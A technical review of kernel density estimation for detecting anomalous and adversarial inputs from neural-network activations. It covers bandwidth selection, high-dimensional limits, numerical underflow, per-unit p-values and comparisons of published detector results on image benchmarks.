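Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth σ that maximises the likelihood of the training data, which is the product of the estimated densities at the training vectors. The density at each vector must leave out that vector's own bump. Otherwise the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks, because every vector sits at the peak of a bump that keeps getting taller. The density formula must also include its constant factor, (πσ²)^(−d/2) for a layer of d units. Without it, widening the bumps raises the density everywhere, so the largest σ always gives the highest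 likelihood.

Held-out likelihood is also sensitive to isolated reference vectors. A vector whose nearest neighbour is at distance r lowers the log-likelihood by roughly r²/σ², so a few outliers can force σ to be large. Carnegie Mellon University's notes advise against the equivalent criterion because the tails of the distribution dominate it, and instead use the bandwidth that minimises the estimated squared error. However, that method gives a bandwidth of zero when the data contain ties, as they would if the reference set included duplicate images.

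Rules of thumb avoid the search. Quantargo's *Bandwidth selector for multivariate kernel density estimation* lists the two best-known ones, where S is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors:

- **Scott's rule:** H = n^(−2/(d+4)) × S
- **Silverman's rule:** H = (4 / (n(d+2)))^(2/(d+4)) × S

The ideal bandwidth depends on the curvature of the true density, which is unknown. Rules of thumb such as Silverman's instead use the curvature of a standard family of distributions, usually the normal, scaled to the spread of the data (Sheather, 2004). Because they usually assume a normal distribution, they oversmooth data with well-separated clusters. Comparing an input only with examples from its predicted class reduces this problem. In tests on pattern-recognition data, Barnard and a co-author found Silverman's rule competitive for most tasks and numbers of dimensions.

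An operator who has examples of anomalies can instead pick the bandwidth that detects them best. Ma and colleagues did this with adversarial examples and chose bandwidths of 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. The largest is about fifteen times the smallest, so a bandwidth that works for one network and dataset may not work for another.

### What very small and very large bandwidths do

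At the extremes, KDE turns into two simpler detectors. Let r₁ be the distance from the new vector to its nearest reference vector, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on. Taking the nearest vector's contribution out of the sum gives

−ln K = r₁²/σ² + ln n − ln(1 + Σ exp(−(rᵢ² − r₁²)/σ²)),

where the sum runs from the second nearest vector to the farthest. The last logarithm is always between 0 and ln n. The score is therefore at least r₁²/σ² and exceeds it by at most ln n, which is 8.5 for 5,000 reference vectors. As σ shrinks, r₁²/σ² grows without limit while this excess stays bounded. With a tiny bandwidth, the score therefore ranks inputs by their squared distance to the nearest reference vector.

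When σ is much larger than all the distances, exp(−r²/σ²) is close to 1 − r²/σ². The score is then approximately the average of the squared distances, divided by σ². That average splits into two parts:

average of ‖z − zᵢ‖² = ‖z − μ‖² + average of ‖zᵢ − μ‖²,

where μ is the mean of the reference vectors. The second part is the spread of the class and is the same for every input. With a huge bandwidth, the score therefore follows the squared distance to the class mean.

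Even for a single unit, distance from the mean and distance from the nearest neighbour can rank activations differently. Suppose the unit's reference activations are 1, 2, 6 and 7, so their mean is 4. A new activation of 4 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, while one of 7.5 is 3.5 from the mean but only 0.5 from its nearest neighbour.

| Bandwidth σ | Score of 4 | Score of 7.5 | More anomalous |
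|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 7.5 |

With a large bandwidth, the spread of a class adds the same amount to every score in that class, and this amount varies by class. A single threshold then flags too many inputs from widely spread classes. Ranking each score among the scores of calibration inputs with the same predicted class removes this effect.

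In a wide layer, even a bandwidth that seems large can behave like a small one. With 5,000 reference vectors, Scott's rule makes each bump 18% as wide as the class for one unit, 54% for ten units and 94% for 128 units. But distances also grow with the number of units. If we rescale the 128 units to be uncorrelated with variance 1, two randomly chosen reference vectors are typically about 16 apart. With Scott's bandwidth, a reference vector 10% closer, at a distance of 14.4, carries about a trillion times the weight of one at 16, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few nearest neighbours.

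### The curse of dimensionality

Density estimation needs far more data as the number of dimensions rises. The course notes *The curse of dimensionality* calculate how many points KDE needs in higher dimensions to match the bound on squared error that 100 points give in one dimension.

| Dimensions | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 |
| 3 | 631 |
| 5 | 3,981 |
| 8 | 63,096 |

The error of a kernel density estimate shrinks more slowly with sample size in higher dimensions. For a smooth density and the best bandwidth, the squared error with n points in d dimensions is proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)), according to Carnegie Mellon University's notes. Halving it takes 2.4 times as many points in one dimension and 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as many in a layer of 128 units.

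No reference set can therefore give an accurate density over a whole layer, unless the activations have a much simpler structure than the number of units suggests. Detection is more feasible than accurate estimation, because the densities only have to be lower for anomalies than for ordinary inputs, and the activations of one class may vary mainly in a few directions. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (Scott and Wand, 1991) gives an example of a density estimate in ten dimensions and suggests that data that do not vary in every direction cause as much difficulty as sparse data. It also shows that the required sample is substantially smaller if we measure the error by its absolute size instead of its square.

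### Underflow and near-singular covariances

Even when the statistics are favourable, rounding can make the density estimate zero. Computers usually store numbers in 64 bits, and the smallest positive number in this format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the exponential of anything below about −745 rounds to zero. In a layer of 512 units, a difference of 1.25σ in every unit gives an exponent of −(512 × 1.25²) = −800. If this happens for every reference vector, K is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so all such inputs tie for the highest anomaly score.

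The formula for −ln K in terms of r₁ avoids this problem. It handles the nearest vector's exponent separately, so the remaining sum is always at least 1. This is known in software libraries as the log-sum-exp method.

Rules of thumb that use the covariance matrix also fail when that matrix can't be inverted. This happens if a unit never varies, if one unit duplicates another, or if the class has no more reference vectors than the layer has units. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few for the 512 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. A barely invertible matrix also causes trouble. If a unit's standard deviation on the reference set is 0.001, a shift of 0.01 counts as ten standard deviations, even if it is only a rounding error.

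Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, drop every unit whose variance falls below a threshold, usually 0.00001. Even then, they could not apply KDE to all of a network's units at once because of the loss of precision. Dropping low-variance units also removes useful evidence, because a unit that is inactive on every ordinary dog image may be the one that an anomaly activates. An upper-tail p-value would detect that activation.

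Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, found that the standard KDE software was likely to crash with many units. They prevented most crashes by keeping only the units with the highest variance and adding a small amount to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. If the calculation still fails, their program returns a score of 0. This default is risky for an anomaly detector, and raising an alarm would be safer. Ordinary inputs often score well above zero in a large layer, so a failed calculation could look like a very ordinary input.

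### Density with and without the second measure

Feinman and colleagues report overall AUROCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN for a classifier that combines density with a second measure, which they call uncertainty. People often cite these figures as results for KDE alone. The classifier was trained on adversarial examples made with the same attacks as the test images. For density alone, they show curves without AUROCs and report how often an altered image had a lower density than its original.

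That paired comparison is easier than detection because a detector doesn't have the original image. An altered image can have a lower density than its original but still a higher density than many other ordinary images.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar networks and measured density alone. As in the original, the detector had to separate adversarial images from both ordinary images and images with random noise. The table gives both sets of results for CIFAR-10.

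| Attack | Density lower than original (Feinman) | Uncertainty higher than original (Feinman) | AUROC, both measures (Feinman) | AUROC, both measures (Ma) | AUROC, density alone (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 74.7% | 0.722 | 0.704 | 0.649 |
| BIM-A | 76.4% | 83.4% | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.684 |
| BIM-B | 98.8% | 4.0% | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| JSMA | 91.5% | 93.5% | 0.915 | 0.889 | 0.858 |
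| C&W | 92.4% | 92.9% | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.914 |

The two studies' AUROCs for the combined measures differ by at most 0.035, so Ma's last column is probably a fair estimate of how density alone performed in the original experiment. Uncertainty added most against BIM-A, whose images lie close to the class boundary, and almost nothing against BIM-B, whose images lie well past the boundary. The network's output there is so stable that 96% of the altered images had no more uncertainty than their originals.

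On the other two datasets, density alone had AUROCs of 0.688 to 0.986 (MNIST) and 0.704 to 0.996 (SVHN), depending on the attack. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues used adversarial examples to choose the bandwidth and train the final classifier.

### Which layer to use

To find useful test images for neural networks, Kim and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the density to measure how surprising an image is. They set the bandwidth with Scott's rule and compared each image with training images that the network assigned to the same class. The measure does not require classes, so they also applied it to networks that predict a car's steering angle.

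They measured surprise separately in each layer. For every attack, they trained a simple classifier on the scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, and tested it on 9,000 of each. The table gives the AUROC for four layers of their CIFAR-10 network.

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 0.933 | 0.618 | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.735 |
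| Second pooling layer | 0.828 | 0.612 | 0.897 | 0.806 | 0.739 |
| Third pooling layer | 0.635 | 0.519 | 0.998 | 0.676 | 0.562 |
| Deepest hidden layer | 0.593 | 0.527 | 0.996 | 0.733 | 0.622 |

FGSM was easiest to detect in an early layer and BIM-B in a late one. FGSM alters the whole image in a single step, which may leave a texture that early layers respond to. BIM-B keeps increasing the evidence for the wrong class, so its effect should be largest near the output. BIM-A was hard to detect in every layer, probably because its changes are small. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, BIM-A's changes were on average less than a fifth as large as FGSM's.

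These results contradict the idea that the last hidden layer is always the best place for KDE. The best layer depends on the attack, which the operator has not seen, so choosing a layer is difficult.

On MNIST, the first layer gave AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all five attacks. In the last hidden layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.817 to 0.945 for four attacks but was only 0.380 for Carlini–Wagner. Kim and colleagues explain that many of these altered digits were less surprising than ordinary ones. Feinman and colleagues expected this failure for inputs near the wrong class. For the same attack, however, 98.4% of the altered digits in their own experiment had a lower density than their originals, and Ma and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.952 for density alone.

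The bandwidth may be part of the explanation. Scott's rule rescales the activations by their covariance, so directions with little variation count as much as the others, whereas Feinman's formula uses the unscaled distance. Nobody has tested this directly, and the networks also differed.

### The same network trained 100 times

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights because training starts from random values. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained an MNIST network 100 times and applied Kim's density measure to each copy. They tested the measure on digits altered with FGSM and on digits with more realistic changes, such as different contrast or added objects.

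| Test images | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| Damaged digits | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.758 | 0.795 |

The spread may be larger for FGSM partly because the attack produces different images for each network, whereas the damaged digits were the same for all networks.

This variation matters when comparing studies, because most train each network only once. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.014, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Two detectors tested on separately trained networks would therefore have to differ by about 0.04 before the gap clearly exceeded chance. Weiss and colleagues tested only MNIST, so the variation on larger datasets could be smaller or larger.

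Repeating the FGSM test with several bandwidths showed that the choice strongly affected both the typical AUROC and how much it varied from one copy to the next. Scott's and Silverman's rules both gave good results with little variation. Using only half of the training images as the reference set barely reduced detection.

### Training a network to suit the detector

All of these studies apply KDE to a network trained only to classify. Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, changed the training instead. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the network gives the true class a higher probability, regardless of how the rest is divided among the other classes. Their method, reverse cross-entropy, first trains the network to give the true class the lowest probability and all the others equal probabilities. It then reverses the sign of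 the logits, so that the finished network classifies normally but gives the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities.

To produce such balanced outputs, the network must place ordinary images of a class near a low-dimensional surface in the last hidden layer. An altered image is then more likely to fall off that surface, where the density is low. The new training did not harm classification. A ResNet-32 trained this way misclassified 7.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training.

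The table gives the AUROC of KDE for the two kinds of training. ILCM is a version of BIM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The high-confidence version of Carlini–Wagner makes the network misclassify its input with more than 99% confidence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, reverse | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
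| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| ILCM | 0.842 | 0.939 | 0.962 | 0.986 |
| JSMA | 0.858 | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
| C&W | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| C&W, high confidence | 0.754 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.996 |

Reverse cross-entropy improved detection in ten of the twelve cases, and the gains were largest where detection was weakest after ordinary training. It slightly reduced detection of FGSM on CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Pang and colleagues set σ² ten times as large for the ordinary networks and the attacks produced different images for each network. Attackers who know about the density detector can still design images to evade it, but they needed larger alterations against the retrained networks.

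BIM and high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks both made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network more confident than it was on almost any real image, but KDE detected the BIM images perfectly and the Carlini–Wagner images much less well. BIM probably pushes the activations beyond the wrong class's usual region, while Carlini–Wagner stops once it reaches the chosen confidence, so its activations more often end up inside that region.

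Pang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.997 for FGSM on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is hard to reconcile with the 0.649 of Ma and colleagues and the 0.593 that Kim and colleagues found in the deepest layer. The three studies used different bandwidths, and Pang's network was more modern. They also counted different images. Pang and colleagues included only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Kim and colleagues altered all 10,000 test images, including the 18% that their network already misclassified. An AUROC for KDE against FGSM is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

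### Finding misclassified inputs

Weiss and Tonella ran a larger test of Kim's measure, with 100 trained networks for each of four datasets. They wanted to put misclassified inputs at the top of a list so that developers could check them first. They scored each list by how early the misclassified inputs appeared. A random order scores about 50%, and higher is better. The second column shows results for the ordinary test set plus inputs with realistic damage.

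| Dataset | Ordinary test set | With damaged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.5% | 65.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55.8% | 56.1% |

The density score worked well on ordinary MNIST digits but did no better than a random order on CIFAR-10. Ranking inputs by the network's lack of confidence did better than the density score on all eight test sets. Finding inputs that the network is likely to misclassify is a different task from detecting anomalies, because an ordinary image can be hard to classify and an unusual one easy. Weiss and Tonella left out adversarial examples, arguing that they do not represent the inputs a network receives in normal use.

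## Kernel density estimates for one unit or channel at a time

A reliable density over a whole layer needs far more reference inputs than anyone has, but a density for one unit needs only a few hundred. For a layer of 512 units, a detector can therefore estimate 512 one-dimensional densities instead of one 512-dimensional density. Each reference input produces one activation per unit, so a wider layer doesn't need a larger reference set. Like ranking, separate density estimates can miss unusual combinations of activations.

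### Density and tail area

Let a₁ to a_N be a unit's reference activations, a the new activation, and h the standard deviation of each bell-shaped bump. KDE can give two different numbers for a. The density is the average height of the bumps at a. The tail area is the average share of each bump that lies above a:

tail area = (1/N) Σ [1 − Φ((a − aᵢ)/h)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This is a smoothed upper-tail p-value. Ranking counts each reference value as either above or below the new one, while the tail area counts a nearby value as partly above.

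Erdil and colleagues use the density and Akumu and colleagues use the tail area, though both call their method KDE. Only the density can reveal a value in the gap between two clusters, but tail areas are on the same scale for every unit. If all of a unit's activations and its bandwidth become ten times larger, its density becomes ten times smaller, but its tail area doesn't change. Fisher's formula or a subset scan can therefore use tail areas from different units directly, while densities need rescaling first.

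### A tail that stops too early

Akumu and colleagues' printed formula for the KDE p-value counts only the area under the density estimate between the new activation and the largest reference value, so any activation at or above that maximum gets 1/(N + 1). The table applies this formula to the nine reference activations used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4), with h = 0.3.

| New activation | Rank p-value | Printed KDE formula | Full tail area |
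|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.138 |
| 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| 2.39 | 0.2 | 0.0015 | 0.058 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

An activation of 2.39 gets a p-value of 0.0015, while 3.0 gets 0.1. A detector that flags p ≤ 0.05 would flag activations from about 2.05 up to 2.4 but none above that, however large.

The cause is the missing area above the maximum, which includes half of the bump centered there. As the new activation approaches 2.4 from below, the remaining area shrinks to zero, and at 2.4 the p-value jumps to 0.1.

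With a large reference set, the missing area is small, and a threshold well above 1/(N + 1) gives nearly the right result. But any threshold below 1/(N + 1) still flags only values just under the maximum. This matters for subset scanning, which tries every p-value as a threshold. The printed formula can give an ordinary activation just below the maximum a p-value as small as 0.000001, which by itself adds 13.8 to the Berk–Jones score.

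Extending the integral to infinity, as Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) do in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, fixes the error. The p-value then falls steadily as the activation rises. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs of Akumu and colleagues because they are computed only from ranks and histograms.

### P-values smaller than ranking allows

The full tail area at 3.0 is 0.0025, whereas nine reference values cannot give a rank p-value below 0.1. To measure the benefit of this extra resolution, Hennhöfer and Preisach applied ranking and KDE to the final scores of standard anomaly detectors on nine datasets, with about 5% anomalies in each test set. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

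They also tested randomised ranks, which replace each p-value with a random number from its p-value range. The table gives the average share of anomalies caught over 20 trials on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Reference values | Ranks | Randomised ranks | KDE tail area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28% | 44% | 39% |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0% | 9% | 35% |
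| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The zeros occur because the smallest possible p-value is too large. On WBC it is 1/107, or about 0.0093, and each test batch had 56 inputs. Benjamini–Hochberg could flag inputs with this p-value only if at least six in a batch had it, but each batch contained only about three anomalies.

Randomised ranks avoid this limit and remain valid. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) proves that they also control the false discovery rate when there are ties, provided that the calibration inputs and the ordinary new inputs are exchangeable. However, the random number adds no evidence. In the example with nine reference values, activations of 3.0 and 300 would both get a random p-value between 0 and 0.1, and the smaller activation could easily get the lower p-value.

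KDE distinguishes 3.0 from 300, but the size of their p-values depends on the width and shape of the bumps. With the same reference values, halving h to 0.15 lowers the p-value at 3.0 from 0.0025 to 0.0000035, doubling h to 0.6 raises it to 0.019, and using flat bumps with the original standard deviation makes it exactly zero.

These p-values can be far too small. Suppose a unit's ordinary activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a longer tail than a bell curve. The largest of 999 reference values is typically about 7.5, and about one ordinary input in 5,000 exceeds 8.5. If the largest value is exactly 7.5 and h is 0.2, KDE gives 8.5 a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small by a factor of about 700,000.

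In Hennhöfer and Preisach's experiments, KDE's average false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target on only one dataset, where it was 11.7%. KDE p-values still have no guarantee, so it is safer to use them only as scores and rank those scores against a calibration set.

### Spikes at zero

KDE also spreads out values that are exactly equal. In the example with nine reference values, three are zero, and half of each of their bumps lies below zero. About 20% of the total density is below zero, even though a ReLU unit can't output negative values.

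The effect is worse for a unit that is rarely active. Suppose it outputs zero on 990 of 1,000 reference inputs and between 1 and 2 on the other ten. A new activation of 0.1 is higher than 99% of the reference values, and its rank p-value is 11/1,001, or about 0.011. With h = 0.3, the KDE tail area is 0.38, because more than a third of each bump at zero extends above 0.1. The density is also misleading, because it is almost as high at 0.1 as at zero even though no reference value lies between 0 and 1.

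If a unit is silent on every reference input, a new activation of zero gets a tail area of exactly 0.5. In a scan that allows thresholds up to 0.5, every such unit would count as significant at the highest threshold, on both ordinary and anomalous inputs.

A better method is to record the share of reference values that are exactly zero and fit KDE to the rest. In the example, a value of 0.1 would then get a p-value of about 0.01. Akumu and colleagues do something similar in their histograms, giving the most common value its own bin if it accounts for more than 10% of the data.

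### Erdil's detector

Erdil and colleagues combine one-dimensional densities from every channel of a network. Their detector works as follows.

1. It runs 5,000 randomly chosen training images through the network and averages each channel over its positions.
2. For each channel, it computes K(a) = (1/5,000) Σ exp(−(a − aᵢ)²/σ²), where a is the new image's average and aᵢ are the reference averages.
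3. It bases each channel's bandwidth σ on distances to the k-th nearest reference value. It tries seven values of k from 1 to 50 and picks the one that gives held-out ordinary images the highest total density relative to copies altered with FGSM.
4. It trains a logistic regression to tell ordinary training images from FGSM-altered copies, using the channel densities as inputs. This produces one weight per channel.
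5. It scores a new image by the weighted sum of its channel densities. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The altered images stand in for out-of-distribution images, which the operator doesn't have. To check this substitution, Erdil and colleagues measured how well each channel detected anomalies by itself. The later channels did better than the earlier ones on both altered and out-of-distribution images.

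Adding densities, rather than their logarithms, limits the influence of any single channel. Once a channel's density is close to zero, a more extreme activation barely changes the score.

#### Results on photographs

Erdil and colleagues tested the detector on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector mistook for ordinary when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better. TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN contain larger photographs that were scaled down.

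| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, KDE | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.8% | 8.4% | 6.5% | 55.7% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 28.4% | 18.9% | 8.4% | 59.0% | 24.3% | 7.6% |
| LSUN | 28.3% | 19.6% | 3.8% | 64.7% | 28.7% | 3.7% |
| iSUN | 28.0% | 22.5% | 7.3% | 63.3% | 29.5% | 6.1% |

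In seven of these eight tests, KDE had the lowest share of the seven detectors compared. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.954 to 0.991. It also detected random noise perfectly, as did Deep Mahalanobis.

The comparison with Deep Mahalanobis is less favourable to KDE than it looks. Both detectors used altered images for tuning, and Erdil and colleagues tried five strengths of alteration. For the CIFAR-10 network, the strength they chose gave KDE its best results on TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN but Deep Mahalanobis its worst. At the highest strength, Deep Mahalanobis would have failed to flag 11% to 13% of those images instead of 19% to 22%.

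The three fastest detectors, including network confidence, need only one pass through the network. KDE was the next fastest, ahead of ODIN, which also measures confidence, and Deep Mahalanobis. Both of these were slower because they alter each input before scoring it.

#### Results on brain scans

Because the detector doesn't use classes, it also works on networks that aren't classifiers. Erdil and colleagues applied it to a network that divides brain scans into 15 regions, including the background. They trained one copy on scans from Caltech and another on scans from the Human Connectome Project (HCP). Both training sets were T1 scans, and some of the unfamiliar scans were T2, which show the same tissue with different contrast. For comparison, they also applied KDE directly to the pixels, as Bishop had applied it to a network's twelve inputs.

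| Trained on | Unfamiliar scans | AUROC, KDE on channels | AUROC, KDE on pixels | Unfamiliar scans accepted, KDE on channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Stanford, T1 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 44% |
| Caltech | HCP, T1 | 0.940 | 0.758 | 43% |
| Caltech | HCP, T2 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 40% |
| HCP | Stanford, T1 | 0.904 | 0.390 | 45% |
| HCP | Caltech, T1 | 0.968 | 0.172 | 12% |
| HCP | HCP, T2 | 0.956 | 0.621 | 19% |

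The channel densities had the highest AUROC of the six detectors tested on every row. But the threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary scans also accepted at least 40% of the scans for four of the six unfamiliar kinds. Each test set came from only 21 patients.

### Where the improvement comes from

Erdil and colleagues estimated densities channel by channel with KDE, whereas Deep Mahalanobis fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to whole layers. They tested all four combinations of these choices on the CIFAR-100 network, again measuring the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

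| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian, layer | KDE, layer | Gaussian, channel | KDE, channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.5% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 24.3% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| LSUN | 28.7% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| iSUN | 29.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Average | 24.5% | 30.0% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from working channel by channel. The choice between KDE and a Gaussian matters much less, and on SVHN the Gaussian does better. The layer-wise Gaussian column isn't directly comparable with the others, because its figures come from the full Deep Mahalanobis method, which fits a separate Gaussian to each class and alters the input first.

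Even the small advantage of KDE over the channel-wise Gaussian depends on the size of the reference set. KDE's average was 14.2% with 1,000 reference images, 11.2% with 2,000, 8.7% with 5,000 and 10.3% with 7,000. It beat the Gaussian's 9.6% only with 5,000. A one-dimensional density estimate should not get worse when the sample grows from 5,000 to 7,000, so some of this variation probably comes from refitting the bandwidths and weights.

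Erdil and colleagues say that treating channels separately helps because one-dimensional densities can be estimated more accurately. But high dimension can't be the whole explanation, because layer-wise KDE was slightly better than channel-wise KDE on the CIFAR-10 network. Layer-wise KDE accepted 2.4% of SVHN images and 5.1% of TinyImageNet images, while channel-wise KDE accepted 6.5% and 8.4%.

Another possible explanation is the learned weights. A layer-wise detector weights only one density per layer, while the channel-wise detector weights one per channel and can learn to rely on the channels that react most to altered images. When Erdil and colleagues used the weakest alterations instead of the chosen ones, the CIFAR-100 detector accepted 52.0% of TinyImageNet images, up from 7.6% and close to the 59.0% accepted using network confidence. The reference activations were the same in both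 cases, and only the bandwidths and weights could change.

Erdil and colleagues don't report a version with equal weights, which would show how well the densities work by themselves. That version would need rescaling, because channels with wide bandwidths would otherwise dominate the sum. For example, if a channel's reference values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its typical K is about 0.18 when σ = 0.1 but 0.018 when σ = 0.01.

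Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, come closer to such a test. They estimate a density for each unit with a histogram built from 1,000 or more training images, cap it so that very common values don't dominate, and average over the units of each layer without learned weights. However, they multiply each activation by a gradient that measures how strongly the unit affects the network's confidence, rather than using the raw activation.

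In one layer of a large image classifier, this scaling reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 35.7% to 16.6%. A detector can therefore do well without weights learned from altered images, but it seems to benefit from information about which units matter for the output. Results also depend on the number of histogram bins, which plays the same role as bandwidth. On CIFAR-10, the share accepted was 23.5% with 50 bins and 40.4% with 1,000.

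### Unusual combinations of ordinary activations

Suppose the activations of two units each follow a standard normal distribution on ordinary inputs and have a correlation of 0.95. A new input gives activations of 1.5 and −1.5. Each has a two-sided p-value of 0.13, which is unremarkable.

The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 90,

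where x and y are the two activations and ρ is their correlation. An ordinary input has a distance this large with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If both activations were 1.5, the squared distance would be only 2.3, and about 32% of ordinary inputs would be at least as far away.

No method that combines the two-sided p-values can distinguish these inputs, because both give the same pair, 0.13 and 0.13. KDE has the same limitation when it treats the units separately. A standard normal distribution has the same density at −1.5 and 1.5, so any weighted sum of the two units' densities is the same for both inputs. Erdil and colleagues write that their logistic regression takes dependence between channels into account. The regression can give less weight to channels that duplicate each other, but it can't detect that two channels no longer vary together.

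*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) gives a real example in which a network trained on handwritten digits classified a picture of clothing as a 2. The logit for 2 was fairly typical of images classified as 2, but its combination with the logits for 0 and 8 was much less likely. A test of the logit for 2 alone would miss this anomaly, though separate tests of all ten logits might catch it.

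The problem may be common in hidden layers. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports good detection from low-variance principal components that contribute little to classification. Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums of units, ordered by how much they vary. In the example with two units, the low-variance component is proportional to the difference between them. That difference is normally within about 0.3 of zero, but for the new input it is 3.

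One remedy is to convert the activations to principal components before applying one-dimensional tests. The new input is 9.5 standard deviations from the mean on the low-variance component, so ranking or KDE would easily detect it. The conversion requires the layer's covariance matrix, which brings back some of the difficulties of whole-layer KDE, although estimating a covariance takes far fewer reference inputs than estimating a density. The conversion removes only correlation, so the tests could still miss anomalies in more complicated relationships between units.

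*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original units but divides the reference inputs into smaller groups. A range for each unit defines a box. A single box around all the reference inputs would contain many combinations of values that never occur, so the method splits each class into clusters of inputs that activate similar parts of the network and stores a box for each cluster. The anomaly score is the number of values that fall outside the best-fitting box for the predicted class.

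In the example, clusters along the diagonal would each have a small box. A box that included 1.5 for the first unit would cover only fairly high values of the second, so −1.5 would fall outside it. KDE or ranking within each cluster would work the same way, but each estimate would use fewer reference values.

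## Memory and running time

All of these methods start from the same table of recorded activations, with one row per reference input and one column per unit. They differ in how much of the table the detector has to keep and how much it reads for each new input. In the comparison below, N is the number of reference inputs, d the number of units and b the number of histogram bins.

| Method | Numbers stored | Work per new input |
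|---|---|---|
| KDE over a whole layer | N·d | N·d differences and N exponentials |
| KDE for each unit | N·d | N·d differences and N·d exponentials |
| Ranks in sorted columns | N·d | d·log₂N comparisons |
| Histograms | about 2b·d | d·log₂b comparisons |

Ranking takes little computation because the operator can sort each column once, in advance. The detector then places the new activation by binary search, which halves the number of possible positions with each comparison, so doubling the reference set adds only one comparison per unit.

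Suppose the reference set has 50,000 inputs and the layer has 2,048 units. The table of activations takes 410 MB in 32-bit numbers. For each new input, KDE computes about 100 million differences, while ranking makes about 33,000 comparisons. A ten-bin histogram stores eleven bin edges and ten counts per unit, or less than 0.2 MB for the layer. Finding the right bins takes about 8,000 comparisons.

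Class-conditional references affect the memory and running time of each method differently. With ten equal classes, KDE reads only a tenth of the rows, but ranking saves only three comparisons per unit, and neither method saves memory. Histograms take more memory because each class needs its own set. With 1,000 classes of 50 reference inputs each, ten-bin histograms would take 172 MB, because each histogram replaces only 50 numbers with 21.

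Ranking also needs less memory if only small p-values matter. An upper-tail p-value of 0.01 or less depends only on the top 1% of a column. Keeping the 500 highest values per unit takes 4 MB in the example and gives the same p-values up to 0.01. A subset scan with α capped at 0.05 would need 20 MB.

### Replacing the activations with histograms

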